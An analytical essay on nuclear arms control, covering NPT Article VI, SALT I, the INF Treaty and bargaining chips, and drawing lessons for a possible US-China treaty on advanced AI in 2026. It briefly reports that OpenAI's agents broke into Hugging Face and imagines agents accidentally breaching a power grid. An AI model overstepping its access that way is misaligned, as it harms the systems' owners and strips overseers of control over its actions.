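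The negotiators knew they were leaving specific disarmament steps out of the treaty. In *Disarmament as Politics*, Harries (2015) describes how India, Sweden and others proposed a package deal that would have tied non-proliferation to such steps, including a ban on nuclear tests and a halt to making bomb fuel. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that this would make a treaty impossible. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording that became Article VI, agreed with their political judgment and called his own clause an "imperfect obligation". Sweden eventually conceded that states could hardly bind themselves in law to reach agreements, but India did not and stayed out of the treaty.

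The review conferences were partly a consolation to states without the bomb. British diplomats planned to tell the West Germans that the reviews would let these states "hold a pistol to the heads" of those with it. Alva Myrdal of Sweden asked what would happen if a review found progress on disarmament unsatisfactory. Her delegation proposed making slow disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but the proposal failed. The treaty's initial 25-year term left a weaker form of pressure, which the parties gave up when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

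### A duty to negotiate or a duty to disarm

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct from an obligation of result. A doctor owes a patient competent treatment (conduct), while a builder owes a client a finished house (result). If Article VI is an obligation of conduct, a nuclear state can keep its weapons indefinitely as long as it honestly tries to negotiate them away, but if it is an obligation of result, the state must eventually succeed.

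The International Court of Justice (1996) read Article VI as a duty both to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and to "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. The UN General Assembly had asked only whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split badly on that question but agreed unanimously on the duty to negotiate and conclude. A passage quoted in IEER's *Nuclear Disarmament, the NPT, and the Rule of Law* (2000) describes the duty more bluntly, as one "to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects.

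Christopher Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, rejects this reading. He was then the American government's special representative for non-proliferation, so he was defending his employer's record, but his arguments deserve an answer. He argues that advisory opinions do not bind states, and that the judges' remarks on Article VI carry little authority because nobody had asked about it. He also argues that the drafters, who wrote firm commands in Articles I to III, could have written "conclude" in Article VI if they had meant it. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said at the time of the treaty that the article did not require any disarmament agreement.

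Ford's most persuasive argument is that the court's standard can fault a state for an outcome it doesn't control, because it takes at least two parties to conclude a negotiation. If one government makes honest proposals for decades and its rival rejects them all, then on the court's reading the honest government has failed in its duty, although it could have done nothing more except disarm alone. Ford thinks this makes the standard useless for judging any single state. He allows that one might find the parties collectively in breach, which is perhaps what the judges had in mind, but a collective breach gives no particular state a reason to change course.

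The law professor Daniel Joyner is harsher than Ford, and his reading of Article VI puts all the nuclear-weapon states in breach. In a debate summarised in *Decoding the NPT* (Acton, Ford and Joyner, 2011), he treats the article as a duty to negotiate, much as Ford does, but one that a state must carry out proactively, diligently, sincerely and consistently. In his view, talks that only cap or trim arsenals do not count, because the parties do not intend to eliminate the weapons.

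Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation to the 2000 review conference, objects in Arms Control Today's *Misinterpreting the NPT* that outsiders can measure warhead reductions but not intentions. He adds that if words count as evidence of intention, the United States passes Joyner's test anyway, because most American presidents have called eliminating nuclear weapons their ultimate goal. The objection is fair, but it also weakens Ford's position, because good faith is a matter of intention too, and Ford himself asks what country would admit to negotiating in bad faith. Under either man's reading, a government can usually claim to have met its duty.

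Joyner's priorities have since changed. In *Disarmament Is Good, but What We Need Now Is Arms Control*, Joyner (2023) still separates arms control from disarmament but argues that the urgent need was a successor to New START.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, is the only country that has tried to get a court to enforce the NPT's promise to disarm. In 2014 it brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, so the other six could decline to appear. India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, so the Marshall Islands argued that the duty to negotiate disarmament had become customary law, which binds all states.

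In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without ruling on Article VI. A majority held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because it had not first made its complaint clear enough to the governments it was suing. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. According to CSIS, the rulings raised the threshold for what counts as a dispute. The court has therefore never applied its 1996 reading of Article VI to a particular state.

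### The arsenals after 1968

The following figures are rounded estimates by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group whose counts most scholars use. They leave out retired warheads waiting for dismantlement.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 29,600 | 9,400 | 39,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 | 63,500 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 | 8,000 |

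Between the signing of the NPT and their combined peak in 1986, the American and Soviet arsenals together grew by about 63 percent. All of the net growth was Soviet. The American total fell after peaking in 1967, as the army and air force retired short-range and air-defence weapons. But the number of American warheads that could reach the Soviet Union increased greatly, and much of that increase came after an agreement to limit the weapons that carried them.

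At the first review conference, in 1975, states without nuclear weapons complained that the treaty's obligations had been one-sided. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, the United States and the Soviet Union pointed in reply to SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. SALT I produced two agreements in May 1972. One restricted missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines, for five years. The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement capped submarine tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

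A silo holds one missile, but by 1972 a missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. These warheads are called MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. The United States put three on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles in submarines. Those 1,046 launchers could then deliver about 6,600 warheads, and the Interim Agreement allowed all of them. The Soviet Union began flight-testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and soon had missiles that carried up to ten warheads. American officials estimated that their country's long-range warheads, including bombs on aircraft, rose from roughly 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet Union's from 2,500 to 5,000.

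The United States had tested MIRVs in 1968 and put the first ones into silos in 1970, originally to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, so SALT I did not cause this. Its freeze on launchers also had some effect, because the Soviet Union had been adding more than 200 silos a year in the late 1960s. But the negotiators had left both sides free to put more warheads on each launcher, and the competition shifted to that. SALT I is therefore mixed evidence on whether the parties complied with Article VI. Ford can count it as a real and honest negotiation, although Joyner can point out that the number of long-range warheads kept rising while it was in force.

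### What brought the numbers down

The combined stockpile fell by about 87 percent from 1986 to 2025, which seriously challenges the view that Article VI is an empty promise. Ford emphasizes the reductions and calls the American record excellent. By 2007 the United States had dismantled more than 13,000 warheads since 1988, scrapped its last nuclear artillery shell and stopped making plutonium for weapons. It was also buying 500 tonnes of Russian bomb uranium for use in power stations.

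The timing doesn't favour Article VI as the cause of the decline. The article had been in force for 16 years when the stockpile peaked in 1986, and its wording did not change then. But Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union then lost its hold on eastern Europe and finally dissolved.

Bilateral treaties have a better claim than the NPT to have caused the fall in warheads, but they don't explain all of it. The largest one-year drop in the American stockpile, from about 19,000 warheads to 13,700, came between 1991 and 1992. START I, the first treaty to cut long-range arsenals deeply, did not enter into force until December 1994. Much of the early reduction came from matching pledges made without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced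 similar steps a week later. The treaties limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads, but none required either side to dismantle a warhead. They made warheads surplus by removing the missiles that carried them, and they gave each government some confidence that the other was also cutting.

Britain, France and China, the other three nuclear-weapon states, have all been bound by Article VI since 1992 at the latest, and none of them has joined the bilateral treaties. Britain and France each cut their arsenals by about half from their peaks, mostly after the Cold War. China's has grown, to about 600 warheads in 2025 by the FAS estimate, and more than half of that growth is recent. These arsenals moved in opposite directions under the same legal duty, which suggests that governments size their arsenals mainly by the threats they see, although a comparison of three countries with very different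 starting points can't prove it.

Critics of the United States have similarly argued that it was only adapting to a safer world and should get no credit for disarming. Ford replies that the NPT's preamble calls for governments to ease tension first so that disarmament becomes possible. This is a good defence against the charge of breaching the treaty, but it also implies that the easing of tension was the main reason for the disarmament.

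Article VI may still have had some influence. The Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear policy said the planned cuts made the American commitment to the article "tangible". The other parties were to vote on the treaty's future the following year, and officials evidently cared how the arsenal looked to them. I doubt Article VI did much more than give officials who already wanted cuts another argument for them.

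### The record in 2026

New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 left the United States and Russia with no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. Moscow had offered to respect the old limits for another year. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia and China were still urging Washington to accept the offer that spring. The American delegation said it had proposed arms-control talks among several nuclear powers. China's Sun Xiaobo answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such talks. Each government could say that it wanted to negotiate and that somebody else was refusing, and Ford thinks nobody can assign fault in that situation.

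The United States, Russia and China are all rebuilding their nuclear forces. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, its missile submarines and part of its bomber fleet. Russia has replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles and is working on a new heavy one, the Sarmat. China has dug more than 300 new missile silos. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the three governments also want to deploy more long-range weapons and to field tactical weapons that they regard as more usable. The United States and Russia could deploy more long-range warheads fairly quickly because they have missiles that can carry several warheads each, a technology SALT I did not limit. Many of these missiles carry fewer warheads than they have room for, so both countries could add warheads from storage without building new missiles.

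The NPT's eleventh review conference met in New York that spring and ended on 22 May without an agreed document. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The immediate obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it, and Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States and Israel had bombed, refused to accept it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war but also the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious talk about disarmament.

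The draft partly supports that second charge. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five accused one another in public but worked together in private to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first draft and the last: the urgency of disarmament, criticism of modernisation, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START. A reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons also disappeared. The final text called for "constructive dialogue" that might lead to arms-control talks later. So even if Iran had accepted its paragraph, the conference would have asked the nuclear-weapon states for less than Article VI already does.

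Yet the Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* records that the same five governments had jointly reaffirmed their Article VI obligation in January 2022, quoting it at length. They gave up little by repeating the promise, because it required nothing specific.

### An Article VI for advanced AI

Suppose the United States and China signed this sentence:

> Each party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end the race to superintelligence at an early date, and on a treaty placing advanced AI under strict and effective international control.

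The table applies Ford's reading and the court's reading to some things that might happen next.

| Conduct | If the duty is to negotiate | If the duty is also to reach agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A state doubles its computing power for AI while its diplomats attend talks | No breach | No breach by itself |
| A state makes serious offers for ten years and its rival rejects them all | No breach | Arguably a breach, though not its fault |
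| A state makes no proposals and refuses every invitation | Breach | Breach |
| A state attends but secretly orders its delegates to block every text | Breach, if anyone can prove it | Breach, if anyone can prove it |
| A laboratory trains a model far more capable than any before it | No breach | No breach |

The first row follows from Ford's account, since he accepts that a state can comply during a spiralling arms race if it honestly seeks talks. On his reading, the dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 would do much to satisfy the pledge, even if both countries built data centres as fast as they could during the talks.

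A pledge to negotiate, like the one in the NPT, would bind governments but not AI laboratories, and it would not require governments to restrain their companies in the meantime. If OpenAI or Anthropic made a similar pledge itself, it could keep training larger models as long as it met with its competitors and negotiated in good faith. Both companies' promise to admit outside evaluators is easier to check, because after a few months it should be clear whether the evaluators have employee-like access.

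Adding the missing parts would change the last row. The two governments could promise that until 1 January 2029 no developer on their territory will use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, and that a named inspectorate will decide whether anyone has. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the size of the earlier example, would then be a breach regardless of what the diplomats were doing. SALT I suggests that developers would next turn to whatever the cap didn't cover, for example by getting more from models that stay below it. Both governments might also refuse to sign. Castañeda accepted the vague sentence in 1967 because he thought the alternative was no treaty.

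His sentence gave the other countries a standing right to complain, and Harries thinks this mattered because it marked the division between states with and without the bomb as temporary. A country outside the AI race might value the same right, but it would need to use it more often than at a review conference every five years. The NPT's tenth review conference closed in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the eleventh closed two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

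## The INF Treaty: deploying missiles while negotiating their removal

Unlike the NPT's disarmament clause, the INF Treaty specified which missiles each side had to destroy and by when. NATO secured those terms by first deploying about 400 new missiles of the kind it was offering to give up. Some American analysts now recommend that Washington similarly use its AI lead over China, or build a larger one, to get an agreement. How much the missile talks support that advice depends on why the Soviet Union signed.

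### From the SS-20 to the signing

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a ballistic missile with three warheads. Its range of about 5,000 km covered all of western Europe but fell just short of the range at which the SALT limits applied. Crews moved it on heavy trucks, so it was much harder to find and destroy than the older single-warhead missiles it replaced. The Soviet Union had more than 100 SS-20s deployed by late 1979 and more than 400 by the mid-1980s.

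NATO had no missile in Europe with range and accuracy similar to the Soviet SS-20's. Gottemoeller explains that if the Soviet Union attacked with SS-20s, NATO could answer with short-range weapons that would not reach Soviet territory, or the United States could fire missiles from its own soil and risk losing its cities. European governments doubted that an American president would take that risk for them, so they wanted missiles in Europe that could hit the Soviet Union.

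On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers adopted the dual-track decision. NATO would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, starting in late 1983. In the meantime the United States would try to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. Talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. The table shows what each side would have kept under the main proposals.

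| Proposal | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's zero option, November 1981 | None | None |
| Negotiators' private plan, July 1982 | 300 cruise missiles on 75 launchers in Europe, no Pershing IIs | 75 SS-20s in Europe, 90 in Asia |
| Soviet offer, December 1982 | None in Europe | 162 missiles in Europe, to match those of Britain and France |
| Reykjavik summit, October 1986 | None in Europe, 100 warheads on American soil | None in Europe, 100 warheads in Asia |
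| Treaty, December 1987 | None | None |

Reagan had asked for a proposal that he could state in one sentence and that would sound like real disarmament. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, supplied the zero option, and Gottemoeller reports that he expected Moscow to find it unacceptable. Moscow did, because it would have given up missiles already in the field in return for the cancellation of missiles that had not yet been built. The two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out the 1982 compromise on a walk in the Jura mountains, but both governments turned it down. NATO also rejected a Soviet proposal to freeze deployments during the talks, which would have left the SS-20s in place with no NATO missiles to match them.

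The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November 1983. The West German parliament voted for deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks the next day. Over the following months the Soviet Union moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia and kept adding SS-20s.

In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko agreed to hold new talks that would also cover long-range missiles and space weapons. The talks opened on 12 March, one day after Gorbachev became Soviet leader. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he and Reagan came close to a deal on the European missiles, but Gorbachev would sign nothing unless Reagan confined the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned shield against missiles, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for the European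 missiles. That summer the two sides agreed to give up the last 100 warheads each had planned to keep, and extended the ban to missiles with ranges as short as 500 km. By the treaty's 1991 deadline the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

### The case for building a weapon to trade it away

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds or threatens to build partly so that it can trade it away. The argument for using one has three premises:

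1. The rival fears the new weapon.
2. The rival believes that the weapon will enter service unless the two sides reach a deal.
3. The rival would rather accept a ban on both sides than a race.

If all three are true, the rival should be willing to give up something it already has in order to stop the new weapon.

Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II. It could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, and they suspected that it could hit command posts around Moscow, although American officials said its range was only 1,800 km. In his memoirs, Gorbachev compared the missile to a pistol held to his country's head and called his predecessors' deployment of the SS-20 an unforgivable adventure.

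For several years, though, Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that NATO would deploy the missiles. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against them in Bonn, London and Amsterdam, and women camped for years outside the British base at Greenham Common, where cruise missiles were to go. The German Social Democrats had tolerated the 1979 decision only on condition that the West forgo deployment in return for large Soviet cuts, and by 1983 they opposed deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet leaders would have scrapped 200 SS-20s to prevent a deployment they thought certain. If they gave the protesters an even chance of stopping it, they should have offered only about 100, and they might have preferred to wait.

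The vote in Bonn ended that hope. The Soviet leaders then feared the missiles and knew that NATO was fielding them, yet they stayed away from the talks for more than a year and deployed more of their own. The bargaining-chip argument can explain this only if they still preferred an arms race to a mutual ban, and it doesn't explain why they had changed their minds by 1987.

### Gorbachev and the protesters

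Historians and political scientists have argued ever since about why Soviet policy changed. Jeffrey Herf, in *War by Other Means* (1991), treats the West German decision to deploy as the turning point, because it defeated a Soviet attempt to split NATO by influencing public opinion. Thomas Risse-Kappen replied the same year, in *Did "Peace Through Strength" End the Cold War?*, that Western firmness cannot explain the change. He gives more weight to the "new thinking" of Gorbachev and his advisers, who had come to believe that neither side could be secure while the other felt threatened. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the anti-nuclear movement, argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest pushed both Reagan and Gorbachev towards disarmament.

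Gromyko agreed to new talks under Konstantin Chernenko, two months before Gorbachev took office, so the Soviet return to Geneva did not require a new leader. But Chernenko's government wanted above all to stop SDI, and it offered nothing like the zero option. That weakens the idea that the Pershing IIs alone would have been enough to make any Soviet leadership sign a treaty.

Gorbachev also repeatedly made concessions where the West had no comparable weapon to trade. In August 1985 he halted Soviet nuclear tests for 18 months while the United States went on testing. In 1987 he gave up the SS-23, a short-range missile with no American equivalent, although his own officers objected that its range was below the treaty's limit. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in exchange. So he might have withdrawn many SS-20s even if NATO had never deployed its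 missiles.

Without the Pershing IIs, Gorbachev would probably have found it harder to scrap all of the Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He could tell his generals that the country was getting something in return, and in his memoirs he describes the removal of the Pershing IIs as a real gain for Soviet security. Memoirs are weak evidence because their authors are justifying themselves. A record of the Politburo weighing the Pershing threat against the cost of the arms race would be better. From the available evidence, NATO's deployment seems to have been necessary for this treaty but far from sufficient.

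The protesters failed to stop the deployment. West German voters re-elected Helmut Kohl in March 1983, British voters re-elected Margaret Thatcher in June, and both deployed the missiles. But the protests probably affected the terms of the treaty. Gottemoeller thinks Reagan was right to want an offer that the public could understand, though most experts at the time saw the zero option only as an appeal to western European opinion. When Gorbachev accepted it, the United States could hardly refuse its own proposal, even though NATO's supreme commander, General Bernard Rogers, did not want to lose the missiles.

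### Chips that nobody traded

Rogers's discomfort was typical. A weapon that starts as a bargaining chip gains supporters, and by the time the rival is ready to make concessions for its removal, the country that owns it may want to keep it.

The long-range cruise missile is the best-known example. In 1973 Henry Kissinger pressed a reluctant Pentagon to keep funding it, partly because he thought it would be useful to trade in the SALT talks. The armed services came to value it, and the United States has used the ship-launched version, which the INF Treaty did not cover, in most of its wars since 1991. In the mid-1980s Reagan's officials similarly told Congress that they needed the MX, a ten-warhead missile, for leverage in Geneva. The Soviet Union offered nothing that Washington would accept in exchange. The United States deployed 50 MX missiles and kept the last until 2005.

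Moscow cared so much about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, that at Reykjavik Gorbachev offered to halve both sides' long-range arsenals if Reagan would limit it. Reagan refused because he wanted to build the shield.

Some bargaining chips do get traded. In August 1969 the Senate approved the Safeguard missile-defence system by a single vote, and supporters argued that it would strengthen the American position in arms talks. Three years later a treaty restricted both sides' missile defences. But the argument for bargaining chips depends on a fourth premise, that the owner will still be willing to give the weapon up when the rival makes an acceptable offer.

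### Lengthening the lead first

McGuire makes the fullest argument for doing this with AI in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in spring 2026. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. He led policy on China and AI at Joe Biden's National Security Council after working on arms control with Russia at the State Department.

He puts China about eight months behind the United States and thinks its leaders believe they can catch up. He argues that while they believe this, they will refuse any agreement that holds them back, or sign it and cheat. He would therefore stop China from buying, smuggling or renting American chips, or making its own with American equipment. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so cutting off these sources could extend the American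 lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to value even modest limits on it, and they would keep to a deal because they would expect the United States to detect and punish violations.

McGuire also wants talks in the meantime, but only about safety, not export controls. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace likewise says Washington should reject any trade of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024.

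McGuire's proposal resembles the dual-track decision, but NATO offered from the beginning to cancel the missiles it was building if the Soviet Union gave up its own. McGuire offers China no such exchange at the start, and later only modest limits on American systems. Salib's proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) is closer to NATO's approach. He argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that slows both countries.

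McGuire's plan would also take time. The American lead cannot grow by more than one month per month. If Chinese developers stopped work entirely, the gap would take 10 months to grow from 8 months to 18, and 16 months to reach 24. If they continued at half the American pace, it would take 20 months to reach 18 and 32 months to reach 24, which from May 2026 means January 2028 and January 2029. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months, so American models would improve 32-fold in 20 months and 256-fold in 32. The swarm of agents that Amodei fears could arrive before either date. The Soviet Union saw the Pershing IIs coming for four years and made no acceptable offer, which weakens the reply McGuire could give, that China only has to see the gap widening.

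Experts disagree about how Beijing would react to falling further behind. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind, which supports McGuire. In the same article, Daniel Remler of CNAS doubts that Beijing would seek a negotiated solution, particularly from what it sees as a position of disadvantage. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Chinese leaders doubt they can control the most advanced models, they may settle for good-enough AI built into weapons and factories, and try to hinder US efforts to turn better models into real-world advantage.

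Another reason for doubt comes from McGuire himself, who reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Anyone who holds that view would see an American offer modelled on the INF Treaty as a trap.

### Whether unequal rivals sign treaties

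A common objection to negotiating from a long lead is that rivals limit arms only when they are equal. Mahmood (2026) writes in a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either between countries already at overall parity or after one country had concluded that it could not win and had better lock in a disadvantage. He adds that no treaty between unequal states has made the leader give up its overall advantage or constrained the other side's development of a critical technology.

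The two halves of this claim lead to opposite advice. If treaties require parity, widening the American lead makes a treaty less likely, but if they require one side to despair of winning, McGuire should want to widen it. The claim is also hard to refute, because whenever two unequal states sign a treaty, a defender can say that the weaker state must have given up on winning. It therefore needs independent evidence of what the weaker side believed.

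In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with long-range weapons, so the INF Treaty fits the requirement of overall parity. But the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many of the banned missiles as the United States and, because each SS-20 carried three warheads, roughly four times as many deployed warheads. A state can evidently give up a large lead in one kind of weapon if its safety doesn't depend on that lead. AI is a harder case because many officials in Washington think the country's safety does depend on leading in it.

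SALT I's ceilings let the Soviet Union keep more silos and submarine launchers than the United States. The United States accepted this because its lead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads kept the overall balance roughly equal. Many senators disliked the result, and Henry Jackson got Congress to ask that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Mahmood cites the identical ceilings of SALT II and later agreements as evidence for his claim, but they were identical partly because of Jackson's demand.

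The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is harder to reconcile with the claim. Although the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, they agreed, together with Britain, to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. McGuire attributes this treaty and the hotline agreement of the same year to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both governments nine months earlier. The treaty did not threaten the American lead, since both countries could go on testing underground, and neither did the hotline. Unequal rivals can apparently agree on rules that leave the leader's advantage intact, even if they cannot agree to limit the competition itself.

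McGuire's best precedent may be the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. It limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five navies, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The United States was then building a fleet that would probably have become the strongest in the world. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. Its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent of the American tonnage because he thought Japan would lose an unrestricted naval arms race. American codebreakers were reading his government's cables and knew it would settle for 60 percent.

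But the United States also made concessions. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction, and Washington later promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. So the leader gave up an advantage it expected to have, contrary to Mahmood's second claim, although Congress was already reluctant to pay for the ships. The terms also antagonized many Japanese naval officers, who had insisted on 70 percent. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

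A Washington Treaty for AI would require the United States to stop building some of its data centres, or leave some of its chips idle, in return for China accepting a lower limit. McGuire's modest constraints might amount to that, but he does not specify them.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in the spring to begin talks on AI safety. Their governments' previous attempt, in Geneva in 2024, had gone badly. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side, according to the Carnegie Endowment, sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

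Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, hold another exchange by November, and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidental conflict less likely. They don't restrain either country's AI development or include verification, so they resemble the 1963 hotline much more than the INF Treaty.

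The channel could still be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the victim mistook it for a deliberate attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments have not made clear which incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

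Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Press accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, so the promised November exchange may have been the leaders' conversation.

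Bessent said after the talks that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This was the most specific result of the talks and would count as arms control, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from them. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi's words more loosely, as a call to work together so that AI "remains under human control".

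After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" in the AI race and put its lead at between one and two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes his adviser David Sacks as saying that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify one anyway. Trump's position hurts the prospects of both McGuire's plan and Amodei's, because a president who sees a lead as a reason to share nothing is unlikely to trade part of it away once it has grown.

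China's government presents itself as more cautious about AI than America. Its diplomats blame American companies for the most dangerous advances, and its foreign ministry accused Washington in September of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Its intelligence chief warned publicly the same month that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Yet in its current five-year plan, the government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and American officials say Chinese groups are trying to copy the leading American models.

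Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. McGuire had recommended closing that loophole. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and Xi then gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the escalation of export controls and sees Trump as its best chance of doing so. The pressure got Beijing's attention, but Beijing wanted relief from the controls, and McGuire and the Carnegie Endowment both want to keep the controls out of any bargain over AI safety.

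## Banning one class of weapon while others remain

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles, but it let them keep other weapons that could hit most of the same targets. This is largely why both governments could accept the treaty. A treaty on advanced AI might also have to leave its parties an alternative to what it bans, and it is not obvious what that alternative would be.

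The table divides the missiles by type, with totals from Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

| | Intermediate-range missiles | Shorter-range missiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 234 Pershing IIs, 443 cruise missiles | 169 Pershing IAs | 846 |
| Soviet Union | 654 SS-20s, 149 SS-4s, 6 SS-5s, 80 cruise missiles | 718 SS-12s, 239 SS-23s | 1,846 |

The SS-20, which had started the dispute, made up only about a third of the Soviet missiles to be eliminated. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* reported at the time of the signing that the missiles to be eliminated by both countries had 1,939 warheads. That was about 3 percent of the roughly 63,500 the two countries had held the year before.

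The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy missiles but not warheads, though Atomic Archive calls it the first treaty to reduce nuclear arms. Under its protocol on elimination, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the owner could remove the warhead device and guidance parts before a missile reached the site where it would be destroyed. The United States rebuilt the Pershing II's warheads as bombs for aircraft.

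### What the two sides kept

The INF Treaty banned only missiles launched from land. NATO's ground-launched cruise missile was a version of the US Navy's Tomahawk, and the navy had been putting nuclear Tomahawks on ships and submarines since 1984. The treaty required the United States to remove its cruise missiles from Sicily, but it could keep near-identical ones on a ship offshore.

Both countries continued to work on strategic weapons, the long-range forces they aimed at each other's homelands. The United States finished deploying the MX missile, began putting the new Trident II missile on submarines in 1990, and developed the B-2 stealth bomber. The Soviet Union was fielding two new mobile missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, along with an improved version of its heavy SS-18, a new class of missile submarine and the Tu-160 bomber.

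Many of these weapons were substitutes for the banned missiles, meaning they served the same purpose. NATO could still threaten Soviet territory with American bombers based in Britain and with submarine warheads assigned to its supreme commander. Soviet planners could aim some of their intercontinental missiles at western Europe. Each side therefore lost a useful weapon but kept its ability to deter the other. General Rogers essentially complained that NATO's substitutes were worse than the missiles it was giving up.

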